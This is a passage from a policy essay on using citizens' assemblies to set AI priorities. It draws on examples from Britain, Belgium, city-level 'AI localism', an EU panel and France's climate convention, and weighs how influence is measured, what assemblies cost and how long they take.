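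In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent national assembly on AI. It cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI. The recommendation came from a one-day meeting of 99 people, mostly from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups. They were not a random sample, and people who spend a day deliberating about AI are likely to value deliberation. Demos, a British think tank, also wants any British law on AI to include a "deliberative platform" (Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*). Burnham's announcements on November 30 did not include an assembly.

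A permanent assembly already exists on a small scale. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a council of 24 citizens that chooses the subjects for larger assemblies. Having citizens rather than a ministry choose the subjects partly solves the problem of agenda control. The regional parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. However, the region has fewer than 80,000 people, and its assemblies have dealt with subjects such as care and housing, which members know from their own experience.

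Others would start with cities. In 2020 Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" for the rules that cities and regions were already making, such as San Francisco's ban on face recognition by its police and other agencies. The argument for local rules also counts against the single global assembly that Landemore and her colleagues proposed. The same AI system can help people in one place and hurt them in another. Residents can see how their own council uses it and know which officials to blame, while a global assembly has no such officials. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to answer it.

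Local assemblies are far better suited to risks a city can control, such as police use of cameras, than to risks like a company on another continent losing control of a model. If assemblies met only in cities, they would discuss what cities can change and leave catastrophic risks out of their reports. The Swiss report may have omitted them for the same reason. Local groups could still help with the larger question if many of them were asked it in the same words. If fifty towns each divided $100 million between the two ministries, the results would show how much the answer varied and whether it depended on the place or the briefing.

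### From hand-over to law

A standing assembly is useful only if someone acts on its recommendations. The EU's latest effort shows how recommendations can be formally handed to officials. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months to discuss how to strengthen democracy. In November 2026 they gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, The Brussels Times reports. AI was one of many subjects, alongside social media, education and preparing for crises.

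The Commission said that the recommendations would "inform" its work, and Virkkunen said that they reinforced its existing commitments. If that is true, the panel's influence is hard to detect, because the Commission might have done what the panel recommended anyway. OpenAI's reply to the 2023 wiki survey left outsiders with the same uncertainty. Influence would be easier to detect if officials published their intended priorities before a panel met and then reported what they changed.

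France went further in its Citizens' Convention for Climate, and people still disagree about the result. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met over seven weekends to find socially fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. The members made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

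Reporterre, a French environmental news site, found in 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals intact. The government claimed well over half, counting proposals it had carried out in part. The members were closer to Reporterre's view, giving the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 early that year for how it had treated their proposals.

Much of the disagreement comes from how people count compromises. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in less than four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared many of the routes, so the government could count the proposal as adopted while a critic could count it as gutted. If 15 of the 149 proposals became law intact, 85 became law in a weaker form and 49 failed, the success rate would be 10% counting only the intact proposals, 67% counting the weakened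 ones as well, or 39% counting each weakened one as half. None of these rates accounts for the size of each measure, so a new label on advertisements counts as much as a tax.

The convention clearly had some effect, because the climate law of August 2021 contains measures that members designed. The convention also showed that a president's promise binds neither parliament nor the president. Macron later supported the members' proposal to write environmental protection into Article 1 of the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the referendum never took place.

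An assembly on AI priorities could avoid part of the argument about counting by recommending how to divide a budget. If residents recommended spending 60% of the money on testing advanced models, and the government raised that share from the 40% in its published plan to 55%, it would have moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. Both sides would agree on the size of the change, though nobody could be sure that the residents had caused it.

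### Cost and delay

The French convention cost more than €5 million, which is about 1% of the £500 million in the British Budget, or about 6% of a single year's $100 million. That cost would be easy to justify if the assembly stopped even a small part of the money from going to the wrong place. A meeting of sixty people would probably cost less than one of 150. Cost is therefore a weak objection to holding an assembly, except for a poor country or a small city.

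Time is a stronger one, although existing institutions aren't fast either.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| European panel on democracy | Three months of meetings |
| French convention, from first meeting to proposals | Just under nine months |
| French convention, from first meeting to climate law | 22 months |
| Inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights | 14 months |
| Britain's promised law on the most powerful models | More than 28 months so far, with no bill |

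The French convention produced its proposals faster than the British committee produced its report. The French process took 22 months from first meeting to law, which compares well with Britain's wait for a bill. Only the executive moved quickly. Burnham set up his committee within days, but he did so after an attack and on the advice of a few people.

If Britain convened an assembly in January 2027 and it took as long as the French one, it would report around the end of September, in time for the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28. But the AI Futures Project calculates that companies will have reached the Automated Coder a few months before then. A law that took as long as the French one would not follow until late 2028. If the slower forecasts are right, that wait of nearly two years is acceptable. The government can't know which forecast to believe, so it would be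 unwise to delay emergency powers or tests of advanced models until an assembly had finished. It could fund both provisionally and let the assembly recommend a different division of the money for the following year.

A standing assembly would save organisers the months needed to recruit and brief a whole new group. But members who served for years would come to depend on the same officials and experts, and might adopt their assumptions. Replacing a third of the sixty residents every six months would limit this, because nobody would serve for more than eighteen months, and forty members would still have some experience at any time. The newcomers would also be more likely to ask why a question was on the agenda.
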